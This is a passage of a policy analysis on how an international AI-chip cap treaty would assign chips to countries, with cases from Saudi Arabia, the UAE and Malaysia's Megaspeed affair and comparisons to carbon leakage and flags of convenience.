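A draft Saudi law could make the kingdom's chips harder to assign to a country. The Global AI Hub Law, which the Saudi communications regulator published for comment in April 2025, would allow "data embassies", data centers in Saudi Arabia where the law of a guest country applies. A guest government could have a center for its own use, or a company could run one under an agreement between the two governments. A third version would let a provider in Saudi Arabia keep a foreign customer's data under the law of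 the customer's country.

Estonia already has an arrangement like this in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of important government databases in a data center that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonia's approval. Jesse Marks, who runs a research and advisory firm, told EnterpriseAM that the Emiratis have been at the forefront of discussions about data embassies, though no Gulf state has one yet. He thinks the main difficulty is asking a host to accept work on its territory that it can't see.

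Governing law would be a fifth link between a chip and a country. Suppose Humain owns 50,000 chips in Riyadh and reserves them for the Indian government under Indian law. The chips count toward Saudi Arabia under the owner and parent rules and toward India under the user rule. Under the host-state rule, they should count toward India only if India alone can admit inspectors and shut the machines down, as with a foreign military base. If Saudi officials can still enter, the chips should count toward Saudi Arabia, whatever law applies to the data.

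The version for companies would be the easiest to abuse. If choosing a foreign law were enough to change the count, Saudi Arabia could keep a large campus off its own total by agreeing to apply the law of a country with room under its cap there. Data protection and chip counting should therefore be separate. A guest country's courts could decide who may read the data on a machine, but the machine would still count toward Saudi Arabia's total.

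### What the UAE controls

Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE government's head of cyber security, said in November 2026 that data centers must be "secured as sovereign assets", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). He said this should cover substations, cable routes, and vendors with remote access.

The UAE would harm its own interests by using its powers as host against American companies. It could seize 400,000 chips, but it would need American suppliers to repair and replace them, and it relies on the United States for much of its defense. Seizing the chips would probably give it a few years of computing power but lose it the whole project.

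The US government has the most influence over the chips before they are delivered. If G42's approval expires in April 2027, BIS can refuse licenses for later shipments, but it can't remove the chips already in Abu Dhabi. BIS's rules also cover transfers within the UAE, so G42 generally can't transfer its chips to an unapproved Emirati company without a license.

The United States also wants to monitor how G42's chips are used. In April 2026 the State Department acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" and said that G42 and its American partners were exploring a shared monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Helberg said the system could assure American policymakers that nobody was gaining improper access to the clusters. A treaty body would need its own access to the system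 before it could rely on the results.

### Iranian strikes and damaged chips

The host's control also depends on its ability to defend the site. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in July. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its UAE zones.

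Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck a site in Bahrain because it provided intelligence to the American military. They treated the site as American because of its owner and alleged user, despite its location. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

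Emirati officials have since begun to revise the campus plan. According to Reuters' sources, the first phase will go ahead with added protection, but the rest will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

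Spreading 4 gigawatts across ten sites would not hide much, because each 400-megawatt site would hold about 140,000 chips and need large power lines. A small military site inside a mountain would be harder to find, and the July rule lets the Emirati armed forces import advanced chips without a license. Under a host-state rule, inspectors would need access to such sites, and the UAE would have strong reasons to refuse.

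A treaty would also need a rule for damaged chips. If broken chips counted until inspectors certified their destruction, as in the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, Amazon's lost chips would stay in the Emirati and Bahraini totals under a host-state rule, or in the American total under a parent rule, until inspectors could safely visit. Amazon might want replacements long before then. The treaty could let a country replace the chips provisionally on the evidence of satellite images and power records, but the treaty body would still have to inspect the site later, because someone could falsely report chips in a bombed building as destroyed and then remove them.

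## Southeast Asian data centers under each rule

Malaysia has far more land and power for data centers than its own companies need, so it builds mostly for foreign customers. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 12 November 2026 that 55 of the country's 117 approved projects had begun operating (The Business Times, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). Fully built, the 117 projects could draw about 23,500 megawatts (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), more than four times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus.

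People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's current 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. At the 350 chips per megawatt used for the Gulf, those 700 megawatts could power about 245,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents. The true number is probably much lower because many Chinese tenants don't use AI chips.

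Other estimates vary widely, so the figure is rough. Industry and government sources told The Straits Times that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the computing capacity in Johor, which has roughly 60% of Malaysia's data centers. But a source familiar with DayOne, a Singapore-based operator, said TikTok made up less than 40% of DayOne's bookings and used ordinary processors there. Four of DayOne's five largest customers were from outside Asia, including Oracle. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that the large cloud companies in the country were mostly Western and mainly served their own needs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

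In the reported arrangements, Singapore mainly serves as a base for companies that own or finance chips elsewhere. Servers bound for Malaysia also pass through its port, and data travels through its cables. Thailand and Indonesia are smaller sites for some of the same companies. According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals*, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips, has subsidiaries in both countries, and its internal records include plans for computing capacity there.

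### The chain behind one hall in Johor

The best-documented Malaysian case involves Megaspeed. In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was running Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. The report relied on five people familiar with the arrangement, according to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*. Company filings document some of the connections in this account, but others rest on anonymous sources.

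YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, owns the building, and its power company runs the data center. YTL says it supplies only space, electricity, cooling and network connections, so this is colocation. On 20 November it called suggestions that its data centers had helped transfer Nvidia chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue". Even if YTL is right, a tenant could have rented out its machines remotely without YTL knowing.

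Speedmatrix is the tenant. The Malaysian trade ministry confirms that Speedmatrix rents data center space in the country but does not name YTL. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* cites an earlier New York Times count of more than 200 shipments of Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. The United States restricts the export of that technology to China.

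Megaspeed wholly owns Speedmatrix, and another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns Megaspeed. Accounts differ on whether the ownership chain ends there. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state-backed investors. Nvidia replied in 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely from outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. Both accounts could be true if 7Road sold its stake.

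Corporate records show a financial link between Alibaba and Speedmatrix. Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. Apex has a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations, and the pledge was still active on 11 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026).

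There is less public evidence that Alibaba used the chips. Two people told the New York Times that in such deals, Alibaba would first promise to become a customer of a company like Megaspeed, which would use that promise to raise money from investors, buy the chips and find a data center for them. Alibaba and its customers would then log in from China over cables that ran through Singapore. Infrawatch, an intelligence firm, also found systems carrying Alibaba's name on YTL's network at the site.

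Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. The records list large deals with Apex, but they don't identify who ultimately used the computing power or show that any chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Alibaba did not answer when The Straits Times asked about its commercial relationship with Megaspeed.

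### Which total the Johor chips would enter

Suppose, for illustration, that the hall holds 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 67,500 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed planned for roughly that scale. Another Malaysian operator, Bridge Data Centres, had reserved 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed, enough for about 24,000 chips, before giving the space to someone else. Speedmatrix presumably holds title to the chips, since it pledged the equipment.

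| Attribution rule | Malaysia | Singapore | China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Host state | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner (Speedmatrix) | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Parent, if the chain ends at Swiftdata | 0 | 30,000 | 0 |
| Parent, if a Chinese company controls Swiftdata | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| User, if Alibaba rents all the chips | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |

Based on the ownership in the public filings, China's total would be zero under every rule except the user rule, even if everything the New York Times reported is true. The parent rule would arguably overstate Singapore's total by including 30,000 chips that are in another country and, according to the reports, serve customers in a third.

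Applying both ceilings wouldn't restrain Alibaba either, because the chips would count toward Malaysia's territorial ceiling and Singapore's national one. A ban on holding chips abroad would make the arrangement illegal, but Megaspeed could make it legal again by selling the chips to a Malaysian company that kept Alibaba as a customer.

The pledge could also change the totals if Speedmatrix defaulted and Apex took title. The chips would then count toward Singapore under the owner rule, because Apex is incorporated there. Under the parent rule they would count toward China, because Alibaba has its headquarters there, although its top holding company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. American export rules would probably block the transfer.

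### When a customer pays like an owner

Reuters' figures suggest that the line between renting and owning was thin. One entry involving Apex recorded a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another recorded an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips:

$2.12 billion / 615 ≈ $3.45 million per system

$1.52 billion / 440 ≈ $3.45 million per system

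If the systems were alike, the deposit roughly equaled the price of the machines. A customer that puts up the whole cost in advance takes on much of an owner's usual risk, especially if the provider has few other assets. Some of the agreements with Apex ran through 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), and three or four years could be most of a chip's useful life.

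If a treaty treated the holder of a long lease as the owner, to prevent evasion through sale and leaseback, the parent rule could also count these chips toward China without monthly rental records. This would only work for customers that reserved particular machines for years. Alibaba could avoid it by signing one-year contracts or buying computing time from a shared pool, though lenders would be less willing to finance chips on such short commitments.

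Alibaba is a cloud provider as well as a developer, so it might resell the computing time. If it rented half the Johor chips to an Indonesian retailer that chose its own software, those 15,000 chips would count toward Indonesia under the user rule once Alibaba disclosed the rental.

### The license requirement for five countries

Until November 2026, American rules made it easier for a Chinese company to rent advanced chips from a Singapore-owned company in Malaysia than to buy them. The rule that BIS issued that month restricts such rentals once Chinese companies' access to a data center passes 12,000,000 TPP, which the Johor example would exceed many times over. Since 19 November, a separate provision has required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS named these five because it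 considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and A&O Shearman notes that the Commerce Department can add more countries.

BIS decides these license applications case by case, considering the effect on American security, the quality of the country's export controls, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. Malaysia can therefore improve its companies' chances by tightening its export controls. For the UAE, by contrast, BIS presumes it will approve a license.

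Final recipients and end users with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files the monthly reports. Because the provision also covers transfers within a country, its effect depends on who stands on each side of a sale, even when the servers stay in one building:

| Transaction | License needed under the five-country provision? |
|---|---|
| Oracle brings chips to a hall in Johor for its own use | No, but the exporter must report it |
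| A Malaysian cloud company imports the same chips for local hospitals | Yes |
| The Malaysian company resells them to another Malaysian company | Yes |
| The Malaysian company resells them to Oracle | No, but the seller must report it |

A Malaysian company needs permission to equip a data center in its own country, but an American competitor does not, which gives American companies an advantage in new projects.

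Holland & Knight point out that the exemption is wider than the one for the UAE because American-owned companies don't need BIS's approval in advance. An American operator in Johor would still need a license to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company.

### Seven names on the Entity List

BIS also acted against Megaspeed directly, adding seven companies to the Entity List on 23 November. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), BIS will presume that license applications involving them should be denied. BIS cited a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. This is an administrative judgment, and no court has found that they diverted chips.

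The seven companies are Megaspeed, Swiftdata and Apex in Singapore, Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia, Megaspeed's Thai company, and PT Megaspeed International. BIS listed PT Megaspeed under Malaysia, but the Malaysian trade ministry replied that it is an Indonesian subsidiary with no operations in Malaysia. A similar mistake in a treaty register could add a company's chips to the wrong country's total.

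A company's parent can change easily, as MSFusion's did. Megaspeed described MSFusion as a wholly owned subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 its sole shareholder was a Cayman Islands company, WFCT Cayman Holdings. If MSFusion owned chips, the owner rule would count them toward Malaysia both before and after the change. Under the parent rule, the chips would no longer count toward Singapore, and inspectors would need to find out who controls WFCT before assigning them to another country.

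The listing also leaves gaps because BIS has suspended the affiliates rule. Megaspeed reported seven subsidiaries in its 2024 accounts, and BIS listed four of them. The other three were a second Malaysian cloud company (Megaspeed International Sdn Bhd) and units in Australia and the United States. If the affiliates rule returns after 10 January 2027, it will cover the Malaysian and Australian companies, provided Megaspeed still owns at least half of them.

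Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the footnote it usually adds to cover foreign-made goods containing American technology. But a BIS spokesman said exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed was now unlawful wherever the chip was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

None of this removes chips already in Johor. Malaysia's investment agency told data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. If YTL or another landlord follows that advice, Speedmatrix will have to sell or move its machines. A host-state rule would still count them toward Malaysia's total unless they left the country.

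### What Malaysia can see

Malaysia has its best information about AI chips when they cross its border, mainly on the way out. It requires no license to import them, but since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, the ministry says it never issued a permit to Megaspeed's subsidiary. It is checking with customs whether any of the company's chips have left anyway.

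A host-state count needs more than exit permits. The stock at the end of a year is

opening stock + imports − exports − chips scrapped

Malaysia has required permits for AI chip exports since July 2025, and its planned disclosure law would add a record of imports. Malaysia would still lack a count of the chips already in the country and a record of those that left before the permits began. Most of the shipments to Speedmatrix that the New York Times counted arrived before then. Malaysia would need to survey the machines in its data centers once, as the 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require of each party.

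Singapore's authorities said that servers declared for Malaysia may have gone elsewhere, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). If so, a count based on Singapore's export declarations would add chips to Malaysia's total that never arrived there. The two customs services could catch this by comparing their records of departures and arrivals. That requires governments to cooperate, and Singapore complained that American officials gave it little help when it investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

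Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Nvidia and the Malaysian ministry had all visited its sites and found no illicit transfers. The ministry said in November 2026 that its visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared Speedmatrix. Physical inspections can confirm that servers haven't been smuggled out, but they can't show who is using them remotely.

Malaysia's government knows the least about its data centers' customers. Johari said in a written reply published by The Jakarta Post that Malaysian rules have never required data centers to identify their end users, and that the ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, was not surprised, because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements and a colocation company may know little about who uses the computing power in its halls.

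To change this, the Digital Ministry is drafting a data center bill that it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027. Operators would have to disclose where their facilities are, who runs them, who their largest cloud customers are, how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. Johari says the chip disclosures will cover only chips subject to American export controls, so a treaty that relied on them to count Malaysia's chips could leave out Chinese-made chips of equal power. If only the landlord had to name customers, YTL could truthfully name Speedmatrix and leave out Alibaba, so the company that rents out the chips would need to report its customers too.

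Nvidia already requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to identify their customers. It also limits their Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, just below the 50% threshold in BIS's test for a main remote user.

### The customer in Johor, the owner in Abu Dhabi

In Abu Dhabi, the United States mainly wants to settle who will own the chips and whether G42 will become American. In Johor, the recorded owners are in Malaysia and Singapore, and American officials care about them mostly because of the customer they may be serving. If an American company bought Megaspeed and kept its contracts, the parent rule would move the 30,000 chips from Singapore's total to the American one, much as it would move G42's chips from the Emirati total if G42 became American. The user rule would still count Megaspeed's chips toward China.

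The UAE wants computing power for its own government and for G42, so it has a reason to accept a count that includes the chips it uses. Malaysia mostly gains rent, taxes and construction work from hosting other countries' computing. If even a quarter of its 23,500 megawatts went to Blackwell-class chips, they would come to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, far more than the cap of 1 million in the earlier example for smaller countries. A host-state rule would therefore force Malaysia to turn away most of that business or negotiate an allowance close to a superpower's. Under a user rule it could keep the business, but its government would have to identify customers whose names it has never asked for.

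## Where companies would build under each rule

Companies would respond to an attribution rule by moving chips, paperwork or headquarters to wherever the count was lower. How many would move depends on how much the move costs and saves.

### The price of a place under the cap

If a country's companies want more chips than its cap allows, the government has to ration places. The incentives are easiest to see if each chip needs a permit that companies can buy and sell. Let p be the price of a permit that lasts for the chip's working life. Under the host-state rule, a company puts a chip abroad when

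m < p

where m is the extra cost of installing and running it there instead of at home. Under the owner and parent rules, the chip can stay where it is. The company transfers title or moves its headquarters when

R / n < p

where R is the cost of the restructuring and n is the number of chips it takes out of the home country's count.

Companies rarely need to ship chips to move them to another country. AI chips last only three to five years (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025, *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*), so a company can run its old chips until they wear out and install the replacements elsewhere. The cost m therefore consists mostly of differences in power, construction, tax and security costs.

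Suppose a country has a cap of 1 million identical chips, its companies want 1.3 million, and no other country has a cap. More than 300,000 of the chips would each earn a profit of $10,000 over their lives, and the rest would earn more. If companies had no way to avoid the cap, p would be $10,000, and they would give up 300,000 chips and $3 billion in profit. The other invented costs are:

- Building abroad costs an extra $2,000 per chip for 200,000 chips that serve foreign customers, $5,000 for the next 200,000 and $12,000 for the rest.
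- Ten companies each want 30,000 chips more than they have permits for. Each can set up a foreign subsidiary to hold title to them for $3 million.
- The largest company, which wants 300,000 chips in all, can move its headquarters for $2.4 billion.

| Attribution rule | Cheapest way out | Cost per chip | Total cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Host state | Build 300,000 chips' worth of capacity abroad | $2,000 to $5,000 | $900 million |
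| Owner's state | Give title to foreign subsidiaries | $100 | $30 million |
| Controlling firm's home state | Move the largest company's headquarters | $8,000 | $2.4 billion |

In all three cases the country reports 1 million chips and complies with its cap, while 1.3 million chips are running. The permit price can't stay above the cost of the cheapest way to avoid the cap. Under the host-state rule it falls to $5,000, the cost of putting the last chip abroad, and under the owner rule it falls to about $100. If permits traded publicly, inspectors could take a very low price as a sign that companies were avoiding the cap cheaply, though it could also mean that the cap was too high to constrain companies.

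Restructuring has a fixed cost, so it favors large companies. A company that wanted only 300 extra chips would spend $10,000 per chip on the same $3 million subsidiary and gain nothing.

The parent rule is the most expensive to avoid, but a company that does leave takes all its chips with it. Whether it leaves depends on how the government distributes the permits. If the largest company had to buy all of its permits at $10,000 each, staying would cost it $3 billion, and it would save $600 million by moving. If the government instead gave companies free permits in proportion to the chips they wanted, the largest company would get about 231,000. It would lose about $690 million in profit on the 69,000 chips it lacked permits for, which is less than the cost of moving, so it would stay. A government under a parent rule should therefore probably give permits away and cancel those of any company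 that moves.

The $8,000 figure also depends on the treaty having dealt with sale and leaseback. If a company could sell its chips to a foreign bank and lease them back for $1,500 each, it would do that instead of moving its headquarters.

Under the user rule, chips would count toward the customer's country, so building abroad or transferring title would not change which country they count toward. To change that, a company could buy finished AI services from a foreign developer instead of renting chips, or move its own development work into a foreign company. Moving the work would cost about as much as moving a headquarters if the treaty traces users to their parent companies.

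### Who would gain

The host-state rule benefits countries outside the cap that have spare power and money. In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Janet Egan (2025) describes nondemocratic countries with available energy, capital and flexible regulation that want to build the largest kind of AI data center quickly. In the example, putting the first 200,000 chips abroad costs $2,000 each but saves $5,000, so a host like this could charge up to $3,000 per chip, through taxes or higher electricity prices, before the company stopped saving money.

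States with permissive incorporation laws would gain under the owner rule, but they would probably earn much less. Any government can pass such a law, so competition would keep fees low, and most of the benefit would go to the companies. Under the parent rule fewer companies would move, but a country that attracted one would get its senior staff and some of the tax on its worldwide profits.

These results change if the other countries have caps too. Suppose they have room for only 200,000 more chips between them. Then 1.2 million chips run instead of 1.3 million, and the permit price goes back up to $10,000. Under the host-state rule, the countries with spare room could charge up to $8,000 per chip (the permit price minus the $2,000 cost of building abroad), or $1.6 billion in all. Under the owner rule, they could charge about $9,900 per chip, or almost $2 billion, without supplying any land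 or electricity. Under the parent rule, the largest company couldn't move at all, because its 300,000 chips wouldn't fit.

Capping the hosts therefore limits the world total, but it also makes unused allowances valuable. A country with no AI industry would have good reason to demand a large allowance in the treaty negotiations and sell it afterwards.

### The diffusion rule's siting quotas

A government can also limit how much of its computing power a company puts abroad. The American diffusion rule of January 2025 would have done this for universal validated end users, approved companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set no ceiling on how many chips these companies could own, but it limited where they could put them:

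| Location | Largest share of a company's AI computing power |
|---|---:|
| Outside the United States (American companies only) | 50% |
| Outside the United States and the 18 other places | 25% |
| Any one country outside that group | 7% |

The total, measured in TPP, included chips owned by the company and by "all its subsidiary and parent entities". The host state determined which limit applied to a chip, so the quotas used both ownership and location.

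An American company with 1 million H100-equivalents would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 outside the allied group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country there, such as the UAE, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full 25%. Because the quotas were shares, a company could build more abroad by also building more at home. At the 7% limit, every additional chip in the UAE would have required about 13 elsewhere:

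93 / 7 ≈ 13.3

The 7% limit was still generous for the largest companies. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimated that it would probably have allowed each of them more than 320,000 H100-equivalents in a single country by 2027. That implies a worldwide stock of at least 4.6 million for each company. The rule allowed nationally approved companies 5.064 billion TPP per country by 2027, also about 320,000 H100s. A company from an allied country with a smaller stock might therefore have had more room in the UAE with national approval than with universal approval.

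BIS planned to check compliance through reports each February and August listing the chips at every facility. Universal validated end users also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS measured the 50% limit on the reporting dates, so an American company could apparently have exceeded it between those dates. A treaty with similar quotas would work better if it used an average over time.

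### Who supported the quotas and who opposed them

The Biden administration introduced the quotas because it wanted large clusters in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion. But BIS accepted that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded when the rule came out, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND said the government surely knew that more than 75% of AI computing power was already in the allied group, with more than half in the United States. He said the aim was to maintain this pattern. If so, the quotas would mainly have restricted new building.

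Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, defended the purpose by comparing data centers to chip factories. The American share of semiconductor manufacturing fell from almost 40% in 1990 to less than 20% after Asian governments paid companies to build there. He thought Gulf states with more than a trillion dollars to spend could attract data centers the same way.

Most of the recorded opposition was to the diffusion rule as a whole. Nvidia spoke out against it, according to the research firm Kharon, and the ChinaTalk panel discussed a critical statement from Oracle and the lack of support from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. This is somewhat surprising, because the large cloud companies would have needed only one approval to build in most of the world, while their smaller foreign competitors would have needed one for each country. Dylan Patel, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, said on the panel that companies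 with universal status would "benefit massively." But he also objected that the West had too few data centers to take many of the chips barred from other countries. If he was right, the quotas would have reduced the number of chips in use as well as changing where they were used.

The Trump administration rejected the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). BIS also objected that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. That objection would apply to any treaty that divided uncapped hosts into allies and others.

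Two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision from GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule that formally rescinded the earlier rule, confirms that it "has never been enforced." The November rule also removed the data center authorization that included the quotas, as Holland & Knight note, so nobody can know how companies would have responded to them.

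The numbers would not have stopped the avoidance in the earlier example. If every company divided its chips in the same way, the 300,000 chips abroad would be about 23% of the 1.3 million total, which is less than all the quotas except the 7% one. The companies could meet that one by spreading the chips across four countries. When a country's cap is full, a quota that allows a share s abroad permits

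cap × s / (1 − s)

chips there. With a cap of 1 million, a 50% quota permits another 1 million abroad, a 25% quota permits about 333,000 and a 10% quota permits about 111,000. A treaty that wanted to limit building abroad would need much stricter shares than BIS chose.

### Malaysia after the November exemption

Since November 2026, American-owned companies have been able to bring advanced chips into Malaysia without the license their competitors need. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for data centers there to stay strong but shift toward American customers and operators without links to China, according to *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (The Business Times, 2026). They will watch for other operators slowing their expansion plans. Malaysia has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centers.

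Adam Bin Mohamed Rahim, an analyst at RHB Investment Bank, also expects little immediate harm to Malaysian builders. He thinks most chip orders for data centers under construction or close to a contract will go ahead over the next six to 12 months. Companies awarded a record 18.2 billion ringgit ($4.4 billion) of data center construction contracts in Malaysia in 2026.

The banks made these forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and most of the contracts came before it. They were also judging the prospects of construction companies, whose clients are mostly large American cloud companies, so they had little reason to examine who would lose. Their forecast is still plausible because the exemption favors American companies. The rule would then change who owns the chips more than where they are located. A treaty that used the parent rule could have the opposite effect on ownership,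 because an American company near its country's cap would have less room for chips in Johor than a Malaysian one.

### Building abroad without a cap

Kenanga's analysts also mentioned American cloud companies that face restrictions on new data centers at home and plan to build abroad. Egan warns that permitting rules and limited energy could prevent the United States from meeting demand for large data centers. Heim said on the ChinaTalk panel that new data centers had been running into problems with transmission lines.

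So m is already negative for some chips, and companies will put them abroad even without a treaty. Suppose the country in the example has enough electricity for only 900,000 chips. Its companies would put the other 400,000 abroad, the country would be 100,000 below its cap, and a permit would be worth nothing. The cap would not have caused any of the building abroad. A host-state cap set above what a country can power would require it to give up nothing, and negotiators could easily mistake ordinary expansion abroad for evasion.

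Chinese companies' turn to rented chips in Southeast Asia is the best evidence of how quickly companies can change where they use chips in response to a restriction. Demand for the chips collapsed in China as it rose in neighboring countries, according to National Law Review. Most companies would respond less strongly to a cap. Chinese companies had a strong reason to rent abroad because they could not legally buy the best chips at any price.

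### Carbon leakage

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 is the closest large-scale test of a host-state rule under which some host countries have no cap. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries and counted emissions where they occurred. China and other developing countries had no limits, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A steelmaker could therefore reduce a country's total by closing a plant there and importing steel from China. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home.

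The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 assessment estimated the rate for carbon at 5 to 20%, mostly from economic models. In the chip example the rate is 100%, because all 300,000 chips that the country gives up reappear abroad. At the rates estimated for carbon, only 15,000 to 60,000 would.

Studies of what happened after the Kyoto Protocol disagree. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) estimated that commitments under the protocol increased the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without commitments by about 8%. *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012) found that a commitment reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which includes emissions from producing its imports. The effects of the commitments are hard to separate from those of China joining the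 World Trade Organization in 2001, around the time many countries ratified the protocol.

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), by contrast, found no evidence that the European Union's carbon market caused leakage in manufacturing. They studied years when permits were cheap and many factories received them free. In the model's terms, p was below m for most factories, so they stayed.

If a cap were tight enough to make permits expensive, chips would probably move to places the cap doesn't cover faster than carbon-emitting industries do. A cluster in Malaysia can send its output to California over a cable, while steel has to be shipped. Companies also replace their chips every few years and can choose a new location each time, whereas steelworks operate for decades. Heim thought that network delay mattered little for the most advanced models because the computation takes so long. But companies have reasons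 to keep some chips near their customers, including faster responses and local rules on where data must stay.

However, a ban on selling chips to countries outside the treaty, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, could prevent much of this leakage because a few companies make almost all of the most advanced chips. Under Kyoto, nobody had a similar way to stop China from burning its own coal. Leakage could also be slow because new campuses need power, which takes years to arrange in many places.

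### Flags of convenience

Ship registration resembles the owner rule more closely. A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and many countries accept ships from foreign owners. According to UN Trade and Development, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register roughly 45% of the world's shipping capacity, while owners based in Greece, China and Japan control around 40% of world capacity. More than 70% of the world fleet is registered outside the owner's country.

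Cost explains much of this. In 2011 the US Maritime Administration found that operating an American-flagged ship cost about 2.7 times as much as operating a foreign-flagged one, mainly because of crew wages. Owners could avoid the extra cost by registering a ship in another country, and the ship could keep carrying the same cargo on the same route.

The analogy to reflagging ships holds well for chips under an owner rule, because a company can transfer title to a foreign subsidiary without changing where the chips are or what they compute. Whether the chips are used remotely hardly matters to the analogy. If anything, reflagging is the bigger change, since a ship's new flag brings different safety and labor laws, while transferring chips to a subsidiary can leave the data center's operation exactly as it was.

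Ships also show how a rule against paper transfers can fail. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and the country whose flag it flies. But in 1999 the tribunal that interprets the convention decided that other countries could not use the lack of such a link to challenge a ship's registration. Port authorities have since done much of the inspecting of foreign ships, using their powers over any ship in their harbors. A chip treaty with an owner rule would likewise depend on host states to check the machines.

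The shipping figures are more encouraging for the parent rule. Shipowners have registered most of their ships abroad but kept much of the business in countries such as Greece and Japan. Headquarters move less readily than registrations, as the invented costs above assume. American technology companies would also lose the November exemption if their ultimate parents moved abroad. Companies currently have more reason to become American than to stop being American, and G42's reported plans are an example. A tight cap on American-owned chips would weaken that incentive, though Washington could make licenses harder to get for companies that left.

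## Clauses against moving limited items to allies

A country under a chip cap could transfer chips to an ally that has no cap and keep benefiting from them. If an American company sold 100,000 H100s to a British company, the American total could fall by 100,000, and American developers could rent the same chips back over a network. American and Soviet negotiators had a similar worry about missiles, that a superpower could arm an ally with weapons it had no room for under its own limits. They used two kinds of clause to prevent this. A transfer ban forbids a party to hand over particular items. A non-circumvention clause more generally forbids it to defeat the limits through other states or by other means.

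### The strict ban of 1972

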